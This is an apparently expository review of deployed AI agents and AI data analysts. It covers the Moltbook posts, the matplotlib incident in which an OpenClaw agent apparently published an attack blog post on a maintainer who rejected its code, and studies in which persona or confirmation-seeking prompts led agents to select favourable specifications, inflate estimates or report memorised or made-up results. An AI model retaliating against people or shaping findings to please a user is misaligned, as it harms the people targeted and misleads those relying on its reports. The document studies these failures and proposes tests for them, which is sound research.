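Outsiders can sometimes rule out training as the source of what an agent says. Lewis points out that the models available in Moltbook's first days had finished training before the site existed, so an agent that described the site accurately must have got the information from its context. That context could also have encouraged talk of consciousness. By April 2026, OpenClaw's standard personality file opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that read this could have wondered in public what it was without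 any further prompting.

### Instructions written in advance

Irregular timing can show, at best, that a person stepped in at that moment. An agent that posts exactly on schedule may still be following instructions its owner wrote weeks earlier. OpenClaw agents take their personality and beliefs from a file called SOUL.md, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares them to a "programmable persona" rather than an independent actor. An owner can even instruct an agent to act independently. One file reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) states that the agent has "FULL autonomy" and should choose its own topics.

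Asking owners gives some idea of how often they guide their agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts on Moltbook, and 71.7% said they had given the agent a persona or material of their own. The survey can't establish who wrote any particular post, because Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted it.

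When agents' instructions are public, outsiders can compare the agents' behaviour before and after the instructions change. Zerhoudi and colleagues did this with activity on Moltbook, using six edits to the site's files. Around 1 March, for example, an edit added an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and posts per day fell by 48%. They attribute behaviour to the instructions if it shifted after such edits, and to the models if it stayed the same, as the agents' flattering tone did.

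The first inference is reasonable, although there was no comparison group and the site was changing in other ways. The second doesn't follow, because a habit that survived every edit to Moltbook's files could have come from the owners' private files.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February.

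In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh first looked at timing. The agent was publicly active on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but Shambaugh acknowledged that the operator might still have ordered the attack. When Schneier (2026) linked to the story in *Malicious AI*, a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

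The operator then came forward anonymously and published what they said was the agent's SOUL.md. They described the project as a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work, and they usually answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they later told the agent to act more professionally.

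The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included one not to be "an asshole". But it also called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let humans "bully or intimidate" it. An agent following those lines might well retaliate against a person who rejected its code, even though its operator had never mentioned such a situation.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The agent had researched and written long posts faster than a person could, in a style unlike the operator's, which supports the first explanation. However, the operator was anonymous, could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, and might have invented the file. For the third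 explanation, Shambaugh cited Li's study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots, but Li's figure is the share of classified accounts with irregular timing.

Even if the file is genuine, it doesn't show who made the agent combative. OpenClaw lets agents edit their own SOUL.md, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared or changed. Shambaugh thought the operator had probably written some of the file and the agent had added to it.

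An experimenter could give the same file and the same rejection to fresh copies of the agent and count how many retaliate. But the operator had switched between several companies' models, and without a full log of the run, outsiders don't know which model wrote the attack or what else was in its context.

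## How far do instructions shape an AI analyst's conclusions?

The matplotlib dispute remained unresolved because outsiders had neither a reliable copy of the agent's instructions nor a full record of its run. Researchers who study AI data analysts have both, because they write the prompts, assign them to agents and save the code. They can then compare the agents' conclusions to measure how much an instruction changes a finding, even when the agent does all the analysis itself.

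### One dataset, many defensible analyses

There are many ways to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. An analyst can measure immigration as a *stock* (the share of residents born abroad) or as a *flow* (the number of people arriving over a period). Support for the welfare state could mean support for public housing, support for help for the unemployed, or average support across several policies. The analyst also has to choose countries, survey years, control variables and a statistical model. A full set of these choices is called a *specification*, and two competent analysts can choose different specifications without either making a mistake.

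Studies of human researchers show how much these choices matter. In one, described in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In another, described by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 73 teams tested the immigration question and got estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The original studies found little connection between researchers' prior beliefs and their results, but a later reanalysis of the immigration study found that estimates tended to match the researchers' views.

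AI agents also disagree when nobody has given them an outlook. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, test six hypotheses on the same stock market data. Their results varied considerably, partly because some agents measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares. A single surprising conclusion is therefore weak evidence of a leading prompt.

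### From sceptics to confirmation seekers

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* measured the effect of *persona prompts*, instructions that give a model a role or a prior belief. Its three datasets covered football referees, the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed, and television news and political views in the United States. The researchers fixed both the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, so that agents could not disagree simply by answering different questions. They tested four models with five prompts:

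- The *standard* prompt was neutral.
- The *negative* prompt added that the agent suspected the hypothesis was false.
- The *positive* prompt added that the agent was convinced it was true, and that a paper for a leading journal depended on the analysis.
- The *confirmation-seeking* prompt told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour.
- The *strong confirmation-seeking* prompt made this the agent's main goal and added "I DONT CARE HOW".

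The agents completed 4,946 runs, and an AI auditor that read the full transcripts passed 3,303 of them. Agents supported the hypothesis more often under the strong confirmation-seeking prompt than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming data. Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A stated belief alone had a modest effect. The positive and negative prompts led to fairly similar rates of support, and the p-values under both were close to those under the neutral prompt. The confirmation-seeking prompts also told agents to use one-sided tests, make no correction for trying many specifications, and present the most supportive one as the main result. The 66-point gap therefore mostly shows how well agents follow a biased procedure, and is weaker evidence of how a user's opinion would affect them.

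### Opposing beliefs about immigration

Miao and colleagues found a stronger effect of belief in the immigration experiment described at the beginning. Each persona prompt stated a view on immigration law and on what the existing evidence shows. It also told the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible. The researchers used the same design for three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body mass index. For every question, they ran 20 agents with each of two opposing beliefs, making 160 runs in all. Each agent tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

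On immigration, the two groups of agents estimated how much support for welfare changes with each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, or two percentage points. Among 42 human teams with known views, the gap was 0.028. The human teams already held their beliefs, which might go along with differences in training or method. The researchers assigned the agents' beliefs, so the experiment with agents is better evidence that belief caused the gap.

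The agents' estimates also differed more in statistical significance, with a gap in the Z statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the humans. Some of the agents' findings must also have been unusual. The median effect was −0.0017 across the thousands of specifications that agents tried and an AI reviewer approved, so a gap of 0.020 could not arise if all the agents had reported results close to that median.

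Opposing beliefs produced gaps on the other three questions too. On immigration, a similar gap appeared when the researchers switched to OpenAI's Codex agent, and again when they fixed the measures of immigration and welfare support in advance. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a user who disliked one answer could easily run the analysis again.

### How the gap grows during a run

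Miao and colleagues recorded every specification, which let them see when the two groups separated. If $G_k$ is the gap between the groups' average estimates in round $k$, the final gap is

$$G_{\text{final}} = G_1 + \underbrace{(G_{10} - G_1)}_{\text{exploration}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{final}} - G_{10})}_{\text{selection}}.$$

The gap was close to zero in the first round, so the agents did not begin with noticeably different analyses. It widened over the next nine rounds as they looked at their results and decided what to try next, and again when each agent chose a specification to report. Both stages contributed substantially on all four questions. The formula probably understates the effect of selection, because agents could choose from all 100 specifications, including those from earlier rounds, when the gaps were smaller than in the tenth.

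The agents' notes suggest how their beliefs influenced their exploration. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran nearly the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated these as a consistent sign that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that other differences between countries could explain the result, and planned to adjust for them.

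The second agent's objection was reasonable, but the first agent had the same reason to raise it and didn't. Although hint experiments show that a model's stated reasons can differ from its actual ones, these notes fit the pattern in the estimates.

An invented example shows how much such uneven scrutiny can affect an agent's conclusion. Suppose immigration has no effect, and every reasonable specification is equally likely to give a positive or a negative estimate. An agent accepts any estimate that fits its assigned belief and otherwise revises the analysis, up to two times. It will end with a fitting estimate in $1 - (1/2)^3 = 87.5\%$ of runs, and an agent with the opposite belief will get the opposite answer just as often. Real specifications use overlapping data, so revising them would change the sign less often.

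The choice between a stock and a flow measure of immigration had the largest effect on the sign of the estimates. With other choices held constant, using a stock measure cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using a flow measure raised them about fivefold. The odds of using a flow measure were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents, and their odds of using a stock measure were lower. More generally, agents tended to favour choices that gave results in line with their assigned belief.

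The agents did not always make choices that favored their belief. The pro-immigration agent planned to compare each country only with itself over time, an adjustment that made positive estimates somewhat less likely on average. This and the tiny gap in round one suggest that agents mostly learned which choices suited their belief by trying them.

### Why belief mattered in one study and not in another

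Alizadeh and colleagues used data from the same survey and found that a stated belief had almost no effect. They told Claude Code and Codex that they were a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Over 20 runs per prompt, each agent's average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly against the stated belief. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Both increases could easily be due to chance, but 20 runs per prompt are too few to rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for Claude Code's 15-point rise runs from about −8 to 38 points.

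The two experiments most likely disagree because their agents saw results at different stages. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents write a research plan before running any analysis, then told them to follow it and not to tune the results. That left the agents less opportunity to keep revising after an unwelcome estimate, although Claude Code ran many more specifications than it had planned. In this respect the experiment resembles the first round of the other one, in which the gap was also close to zero.

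The two studies also measured different things. Averaging all the estimates in a run leaves out the last step, in which an agent picks one to report, and Miao and colleagues found that this step widened the gap. Miao and colleagues also compared agents given opposing beliefs, rather than agents given one belief with agents given none, and reminded agents to "recall your perspective" at the start of every round. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have pulled the agents' conclusions towards that answer.

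Fixing the quantity to estimate is unlikely to fully explain why belief had only a modest effect in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, because the gap on immigration remained under a similar restriction. The positive prompt also told agents to keep to sound practice and be open about how strong the evidence was, which may have limited its influence. The studies used different models too, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. A more direct test would give agents the opposing beliefs about immigration and require half of them to commit to a plan first.

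### Asking outright for a result

Alizadeh and colleagues also directly instructed agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while the number for Codex rose only from 3 to 5. Yet Claude Code's estimates changed little. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

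The new instruction mainly changed how Claude Code turned its estimates into a verdict. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included an explicit decision rule, such as requiring significant negative effects on at least four of the six policies. Under the new instruction, only eight did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. Only three runs loosened a standard, for example by counting a p-value of 0.10 as support. Someone who checked only the regression results would have missed most of the prompt's influence.

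*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a study in which Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the researchers described searching across specifications as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater in studies that left more choices open. The refusals therefore depended on how the researchers described the search, and gave little protection against it.

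A prompt can also change how a model interprets results that someone else has calculated. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four invented studies and collected 30 responses for each combination of summary and prompt. Another model judged whether each response reached the wrong substantive conclusion. The table shows how often the second model found a wrong conclusion.

| What the data showed | Neutral prompt | "Completely honest" | Look only for flaws | Look for any sign of an effect |
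|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The critical prompt made the model doubt a real effect nearly every time. The 100% in the last row is more surprising, because most of those responses concluded too confidently that there was no effect, rather than claiming to have found one. The study was too small to settle the question. An instruction can therefore distort a conclusion without pushing it in the direction the user wanted. But there was only one summary of each kind, so other studies with similar results might give very different percentages.

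Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether more capable models resist this kind of pressure. They gave fourteen models invented data on hospital mergers with a known true effect, so they could tell whether a prompt moved a conclusion towards the truth or away from it. Hints about the desired outcome moved conclusions away from the truth, often most in the models that were most accurate under a neutral prompt. Part of this pattern could be arithmetic, since a model that is usually wrong has few correct conclusions to lose. Still, a high score on a neutral test doesn't show that a model will resist a leading prompt.

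An AI analyst can be under pressure even when no one asks for a particular finding. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) tested 18 model variants on research decisions under institutional pressure. Under the strongest pressure, they scored between 55.8 and 71.6, which according to the study means a mistake in about one of every three decisions. By contrast, agents without such pressure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) began two research projects with marketable claims but gave up those claims in favour of negative results, although seven of eleven people had predicted that the agents would manipulate or cherry-pick their findings.

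### What reviewers can and can't see

Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer, which used a different company's model from the agents, check the agents' 160 reported analyses. It passed 137, and its pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs on any question. Three experts with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field also judged each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31.

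Reviewers saw a summary of the one specification the agent chose, including its variables, countries, controls and statistical model. They did not see the other 99 specifications, the agent's notes or its prompt. They were told to look for serious errors and not to count a different but defensible choice as a mistake. An analysis could therefore pass even if the agent had chosen it because it matched the assigned belief.

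The reviews are weaker evidence that each analysis was sound. Another AI agent had already checked the analyses and repaired some of their statistical methods. The human experts often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict in only 28 of 40 cases (70%). If the AI reviewer passed those 40 at its overall rate, chance alone would produce about the same level of agreement ($0.86 \times 0.78 + 0.14 \times 0.22 \approx 0.70$). Some of the disagreement between the agents may therefore have come from errors that a reviewer missed.

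Seeing the full transcript helps an auditor when an AI analyst blatantly searches for support. The auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* rejected 53% of runs under the confirmation-seeking prompt and 57% under the strong version, compared with 23% under the neutral one. Its ability to catch such runs varied by model. Rejections rose from 5% under the neutral prompt to 48% under the strongest one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 29% to 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

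The auditor rejected 21% of runs under the negative prompt and 22% under the positive one, almost the same as under the neutral prompt. Those prompts had changed the conclusions only modestly, so the auditor had less to find. But even a careful reader of one transcript may see only a series of sensible revisions. In the immigration experiment, researchers saw the bias when they compared many runs by agents with opposite beliefs. Each group tended to make analytical choices that favoured its belief, and then to report results that fitted it.

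## How can one test whether a finding came from the data?

A single report from an AI analyst doesn't show how agents with the opposite belief would have analysed the same data, but anyone who has the dataset and the prompt can run the agent again and change one thing at a time. A finding that came from the data should disappear when someone removes the effect from the data, survive a change of prompt, and not depend on what the model learned about the subject in training. It also helps to know how unusual the finding is among the results other reasonable analyses would have given.

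### Removing the effect from the data

Miao and colleagues made a second version of the immigration survey in which immigration could be related to people's attitudes only by chance. They randomly reassigned the six measures of immigration among the survey's approximately 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that Sweden in 1996 might get Japan's figures from 2006, and left the survey answers and the other country statistics unchanged. Agents with opposing beliefs again reached opposing conclusions. The gap between their average estimates was 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data.

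Apart from chance, the prompt caused the whole gap in both cases, because the two groups had the same data and the same model. The 40% ratio between the gaps therefore doesn't mean that the prompt accounts for 40% of the original gap and the data for the rest. The original gap was larger because the real data gave the agents more room to disagree. In the real survey, for example, an agent can change its result a lot by switching between stock and flow measures of immigration. Shuffling destroys patterns like that. It also breaks the connection between immigration and other features of a country, such as its wealth, so adding or dropping control variables probably matters less in the shuffled data.

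The influence of the data shows in the level of the estimates but not in the gap between them. The averages below are invented, but the gaps between them are the same as in the experiment.

| | Anti-immigration agents | Pro-immigration agents | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | −0.013 | 0.007 | 0.020 | −0.003 |
| Shuffled data | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0 |

Here the real data move the midpoint by only 0.003. If the averages on the real data were −0.030 and −0.010, the gap would still be 0.020, but the data would move the midpoint by 0.020.

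Shuffling can also test one particular finding. The analyst makes $B$ shuffled copies of the data, runs the same agent with the same prompt on each, and counts the number $b$ that give a result at least as strong as the real one. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 19 shuffled copies gives such a strong result, $p$ is 1/20, or 0.05. The 19 runs would cost about $32 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid. Unlike the p-value in the agent's own report, this one accounts for the agent's search through many specifications, because the agent searches the shuffled copies in the same way. The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data, though. A country's immigrant share changes slowly, so swapping countries' whole histories would be better than swapping single years. Miao and colleagues describe only one shuffled version, and chance patterns in it may have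 affected the 0.008 figure.

### Planting an effect of known size

An agent that always reports "no effect" would pass every test on shuffled data. To catch it, an experimenter needs data that contain a known effect. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a way to produce such data in bulk to train agents to test hypotheses. A language model writes a program that generates each dataset and a question about it, so the researchers know the right analysis and answer in advance. The effect is absent, borderline or medium, and the sample size, statistical method and prompt style vary independently of it. Some datasets contain missing or impossible values, which an agent should notice before it runs a standard analysis.

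The same kind of grid could test the influence of a leading prompt. If an agent follows the data, it should report an effect more often as the planted effect grows, whatever the user expects. The prompt is likely to matter most in the borderline cases, which a test with only strong effects would miss.

Testing an agent on invented data shows how the agent behaves, but not whether a particular finding came from the data. An invented dataset may also offer fewer tempting choices than a real one. One compromise is to shuffle the real dataset and then add an artificial effect, for example by slightly raising support for welfare wherever the reassigned immigrant share is high.

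### Keeping the data and changing the prompt

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, had AI agents search simulated collisions from the Large Hadron Collider for signs of a new particle, and varied the prompt. One file contained 121,352 ordinary collisions and 772 that involved a particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV. Another contained only ordinary collisions, for comparison. The researchers ran each prompt 16 times and used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for the comparisons between prompts.

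The agents scored every collision by how likely it was to involve something new. To measure how well the scores worked, the researchers used

$$\text{SIC} = \frac{\varepsilon_S}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}},$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ is the share of the new particle's collisions that a cutoff keeps and $\varepsilon_B$ is the share of ordinary ones. A cutoff that keeps 40% of the first and 1% of the second has a SIC of 4, so the particle stands out four times as clearly as before.

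The default prompt did worst. Asking the agent to think of at least five approaches and choose the most promising and unique one helped only slightly, and the agent chose the same method in most of those runs. A hint that machine learning seemed necessary helped more, although a few very good runs raised the average. Prompts in which humanity's survival or the collider's future depended on the result did better than short, plain ones. With so few runs, some of these differences could be luck.

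Those changes affected how well the agent searched, but another affected what it reported. When the prompt asked whether there was a new particle, only two runs reported a mass, and the rest concluded that there was no new particle. When the prompt stated that there was one and asked for its mass, the runs reported masses spread over the whole range of the data. These reports were right that the particle existed, but that claim came from the prompt. If the data had determined the answer, the masses would have clustered around 3.5 TeV.

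In some of these runs the agent warned that its number was not a significant result. Someone who collected only the numbers would have missed this warning. The new prompt also dropped the other questions and required a number, so the comparison changed more than one thing. A cleaner test would add only the sentence about the particle and let the agent answer "none".

For a question like the one about immigration, a good set of prompts includes a neutral one, two that state opposite expectations, and versions with and without a hint about method. The opposing pair gives the largest contrast, while the neutral prompt shows whether one or both of the opposing prompts moved the result. The analyst also needs to know how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. Diefenbacher and colleagues checked this by repeating a prompt over five days, and the averages stayed fairly stable.

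A finding that survives every prompt may still not come from the data, because the model could have remembered it each time.

### Findings the model remembers

In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some agents repeated the published findings about football referees instead of analysing the file, and others made up their results. The AI auditor could catch both by comparing the reported numbers with the output of the agent's code. The researchers also chose datasets that differed in how likely a model was to have seen the published answer. The referee study is famous, while the trial of AI assistance for programmers was recent. For that trial, they also reversed the direction of the original hypothesis, so an agent that remembered the original verdict would tend to give the wrong one.

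Checking the code catches an agent that never analysed the data, but memory can also influence an agent that did. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) proposes replacing names with codes and comparing the results with those from the original names. In one example, Claude was asked to rank 100 genes as possible drug targets for colorectal cancer, using only the numbers supplied. It ranked the well-known gene KRAS first and mentioned existing drugs that act on it, which were not in the data. When the same numbers were labelled "Gene_088", it ranked KRAS fifth.

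Across four cancers, coding the names changed an average of 16% of the top 20 genes, while the number of genes that approved drugs already target stayed the same. When the model chose shares from the S&P 500, about 7 of its top 20 changed. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. Cuccarese ran each cancer comparison once and reports no comparison between two runs that both used real names. Coding can also fail to hide a gene's identity, since a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. And a change in the ranking doesn't show which version is better, because a fact that did not come from the table, such as that drugs can act on KRAS, can still be true and useful.

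Hiding column headings removes useful knowledge along with any bias, which is a good reason to leave them unchanged, as Cuccarese does. In *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five models predicted numbers directly from a few examples in the prompt. With five examples, correct column names raised the median $R^2$, a measure of how much of the variation the predictions explain, by 0.34 compared with anonymous columns. Relevant names attached to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.05.

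They also measured how much names affect predictions when the data contradict them. For instance, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does, so the researchers gave the models examples in which width mattered more. They calculated a "prior weight", which is 0 if the names have no effect on the predictions and 1 if the models ignore the examples. With five examples, it ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. In a version with 20 examples, it fell towards zero as more of them contradicted the names. An agent that fits a regression should be less vulnerable, because a column's name doesn't change its coefficient, but names can still influence which columns the agent uses and which results it believes.

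### Reversing what the model knows

A more demanding test of whether a system is relying on memory is to change the facts in the dataset. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) did this with DiscoPER, a system that looks for patterns in wildlife records without being given a question. They reversed five well-known patterns in a set of 800 observations. For example, they moved 70% of the fungus records to spring, although fungi usually appear in autumn. They also removed bird migration by giving birds the same latitude all year.

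DiscoPER writes code to test each hypothesis on one part of the data, then runs the same code once on a held-back part. It accepts the hypothesis only if both tests succeed. Ideas from the model's memory made up a growing share of its proposals as the run went on. The tests rejected those that the altered data did not support, and the accepted findings followed the reversed patterns in that data. Many hypotheses therefore came from the model's weights, but their acceptance depended on the data. The count of ideas from memory is rough because it is based on whether the model examined the dataset while making a proposal, and a model can examine data and still rely on memory.

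Alterations like these should keep the data consistent, because an agent that notices a contradiction in a table may treat the change as an error and correct it. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a way to avoid this in a football database by swapping facts such as countries' capitals and clubs' stadiums between records, while updating related fields together so that a country's name still matches its code. Nobody tells the model that the facts have changed, and the correct answer is always the one in the tables.

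### Do agents change their minds when the data contradict them?

DiscoPER rejects unsupported hypotheses automatically, but many agents have to decide for themselves what a result means. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown chemicals. In 68% of the records analysed, the agent obtained evidence but did not use it. In 26%, it revised a belief after evidence had refuted it.

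The 26% includes runs in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it is not a success rate. Agents also ignored evidence more often in tasks that followed a known procedure (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), and an unused result may matter less in a routine procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels by reading what the agents had written, so it could miss cases where an agent used evidence without mentioning it. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, all well behind current models. Still, 60% is high enough that an analyst shouldn't assume a contradictory result had any effect on the conclusion.

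Requiring agents to record their beliefs may help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. The paper proposes a protocol in which the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and links every change to a piece of evidence. Under this protocol, some hypotheses went from unlikely to likely, or the reverse. The agent reports these probabilities itself, so an analyst would still need to test the agent on altered data to check that the evidence changed its conclusion.

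### How unusual is the result?

Even without new data or new prompts, an analyst can ask where a finding falls among the results of other reasonable analyses. Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this, the *m-value* (short for "multiverse value"). Let $t_0$ be the reported result and $T(A)$ the result of an analysis $A$ drawn at random from a reference set $\Pi$. Then

$$m = 2\min\bigl\{\Pr_{A \sim \Pi}[T(A) \le t_0],\ \Pr_{A \sim \Pi}[T(A) \ge t_0]\bigr\}.$$

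Suppose the reference set contains 1,000 analyses, of which 15 gave a result at least as high as the reported one. The smaller tail probability is 0.015, and $m$ is twice that, 0.03, because an equally extreme low result would have been just as unusual. An m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how surprising it would be if one drew new data and kept the analysis.

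The reference set is hard to get because human researchers rarely record every analysis they try. Miao and colleagues' *Agentic Bootstrap* uses AI agents to produce it. For the immigration question, they added 20 agents with no stated belief to the 40 with opposing beliefs, and kept every specification that any agent tried. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 remained after review, and the total cost was about $100.

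The middle 95% of these specifications had Z statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so reasonable analyses of the same survey could find a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Their effect estimates spanned a range of 0.040, about 2.8 times the width of an average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis (0.014). A reader who saw only one such interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

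Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. If these had been random draws from the reference set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

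Selection may well explain part of why the human analyses had small m-values, but those analyses also had not gone through the AI checks and repairs applied to both the reference set and the agents' final reports. A team that underestimated its standard errors would get an extreme Z statistic, and so a small m-value, without having selected its result. About a fifth of the human specifications also used types of statistical model that the agents had not tried.

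A claim with a small m-value can still be true. If most analysts overlook the same difference between countries, the few who adjust for it may have the most unusual results and be right. Likewise, a claim with an ordinary m-value may rest on a common mistake.

The m-value also depends on which agents built the reference set. Two-thirds of them were assigned a strong belief, and more extreme personas could widen the range and make the same claim look less unusual. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with OpenAI's Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This suggests that the choice of model has little effect on which side a result falls, but it doesn't show whether the choice of personas and prompts does.

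*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* describes a narrower reference set for checking a single published analysis. The researchers gave AI analysts one human team's documented specification from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the team's undocumented choices probably did not determine its result.

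### A procedure for analysts

Steps 2 and 3 below take 180 runs if one uses three prompts, three versions of the data and 20 runs of each combination. That would cost about $300 at Miao and colleagues' price. With 20 runs per combination, one can detect only fairly large effects.

1. Decide what quantity to estimate, and what result would count as support, before running the agent.
2. Run the agent on the real data with a neutral prompt and with two prompts that state opposite expectations. If the average estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the prompt is influencing the finding.
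3. Repeat this on shuffled data, and on shuffled data with a planted effect about as large as the reported one. If the finding survives shuffling, the agent doesn't need a real effect to produce it. If the agent misses the planted effect, its reports of "no effect" mean little.
4. Replace the names of people, places and companies with codes. Compare coded runs with named runs, and also named runs with each other, to see how much of the difference is ordinary variation. For a famous dataset, reverse a known pattern and check that the conclusion reverses too.
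5. Collect every specification that the agents tried on the real data, remove those with serious errors, and calculate the m-value of the reported finding.
6. If the m-value is small, find the analytical choices that make the result unusual, and decide whether they suit the question better than the usual ones.

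## What can a log of an agent's run prove?

Rerunning an agent with one thing changed requires knowing exactly what the original agent received and did. A *provenance record* holds this information as a structured log of the inputs, steps and tools that led to an output, with links between them.

### Entities, activities and agents

Most such records build on *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed features, such as a data file or a chart. An *activity*, such as running a regression, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so in PROV the word covers people, companies and ordinary software as well as AI agents.

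*Usage* links an activity to an entity it takes in, and *generation* links an entity to the activity that produced it. *Derivation* links a new entity to an older one that affected it. *Delegation* covers shared responsibility. If a student publishes a web page because a university department asked for it, the record can include both. Delegation could link an AI agent to its operator in the same way.

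### Tracing a decision back to a sensor

PROV has no specific types for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats each run of an agent's tool and each call to a model as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a named model with particular settings, and it generates a response. Prompts and responses belong to the same graph as ordinary data, so a user can follow a path from a measurement, through a model call, to a later result. To collect the record, a developer adds a line of code to each tool, which saves the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs, and puts a similar recorder around the model.

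Souza and colleagues applied this to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which builds a part one layer at a time. For each layer, a physics model predicts what different control choices would do, another program scores the predictions, and an AI agent asks GPT-4o to choose one. The decision for layer 2 has this lineage, read backwards:

1. The decision came from a run of the agent's decision tool.
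2. That run used the scores, the predictions and the decision for layer 1. It also called GPT-4o, and the record contains the prompt and the response.
3. The scores came from the scoring program, which used the predictions.
4. The predictions came from the physics model, which used the sensor readings for layer 2.
5. The readings came from the program that runs the sensors, which used the scientist's setup for the experiment.

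The decision for layer 1 has its own lineage, so the path continues back to the first sensor reading. An engineer can retrieve the prompt and response behind any choice that looks surprising. If a choice was wrong, the engineer can also search forwards for every later decision that received it, which is useful because one print can have thousands of layers.

The queries in this preliminary demonstration ran on an imitation of the planned workflow, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. One query follows usage and generation links to trace a decision to later activities. Souza and colleagues describe it as finding how the decision influenced those activities, but the links don't show whether the decision changed anything in them.

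### Availability and influence

W3C's PROV standard states that a chain of usage and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, so such links do not prove influence. For example, a painter may mix some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. The standard does not specify how to establish influence.

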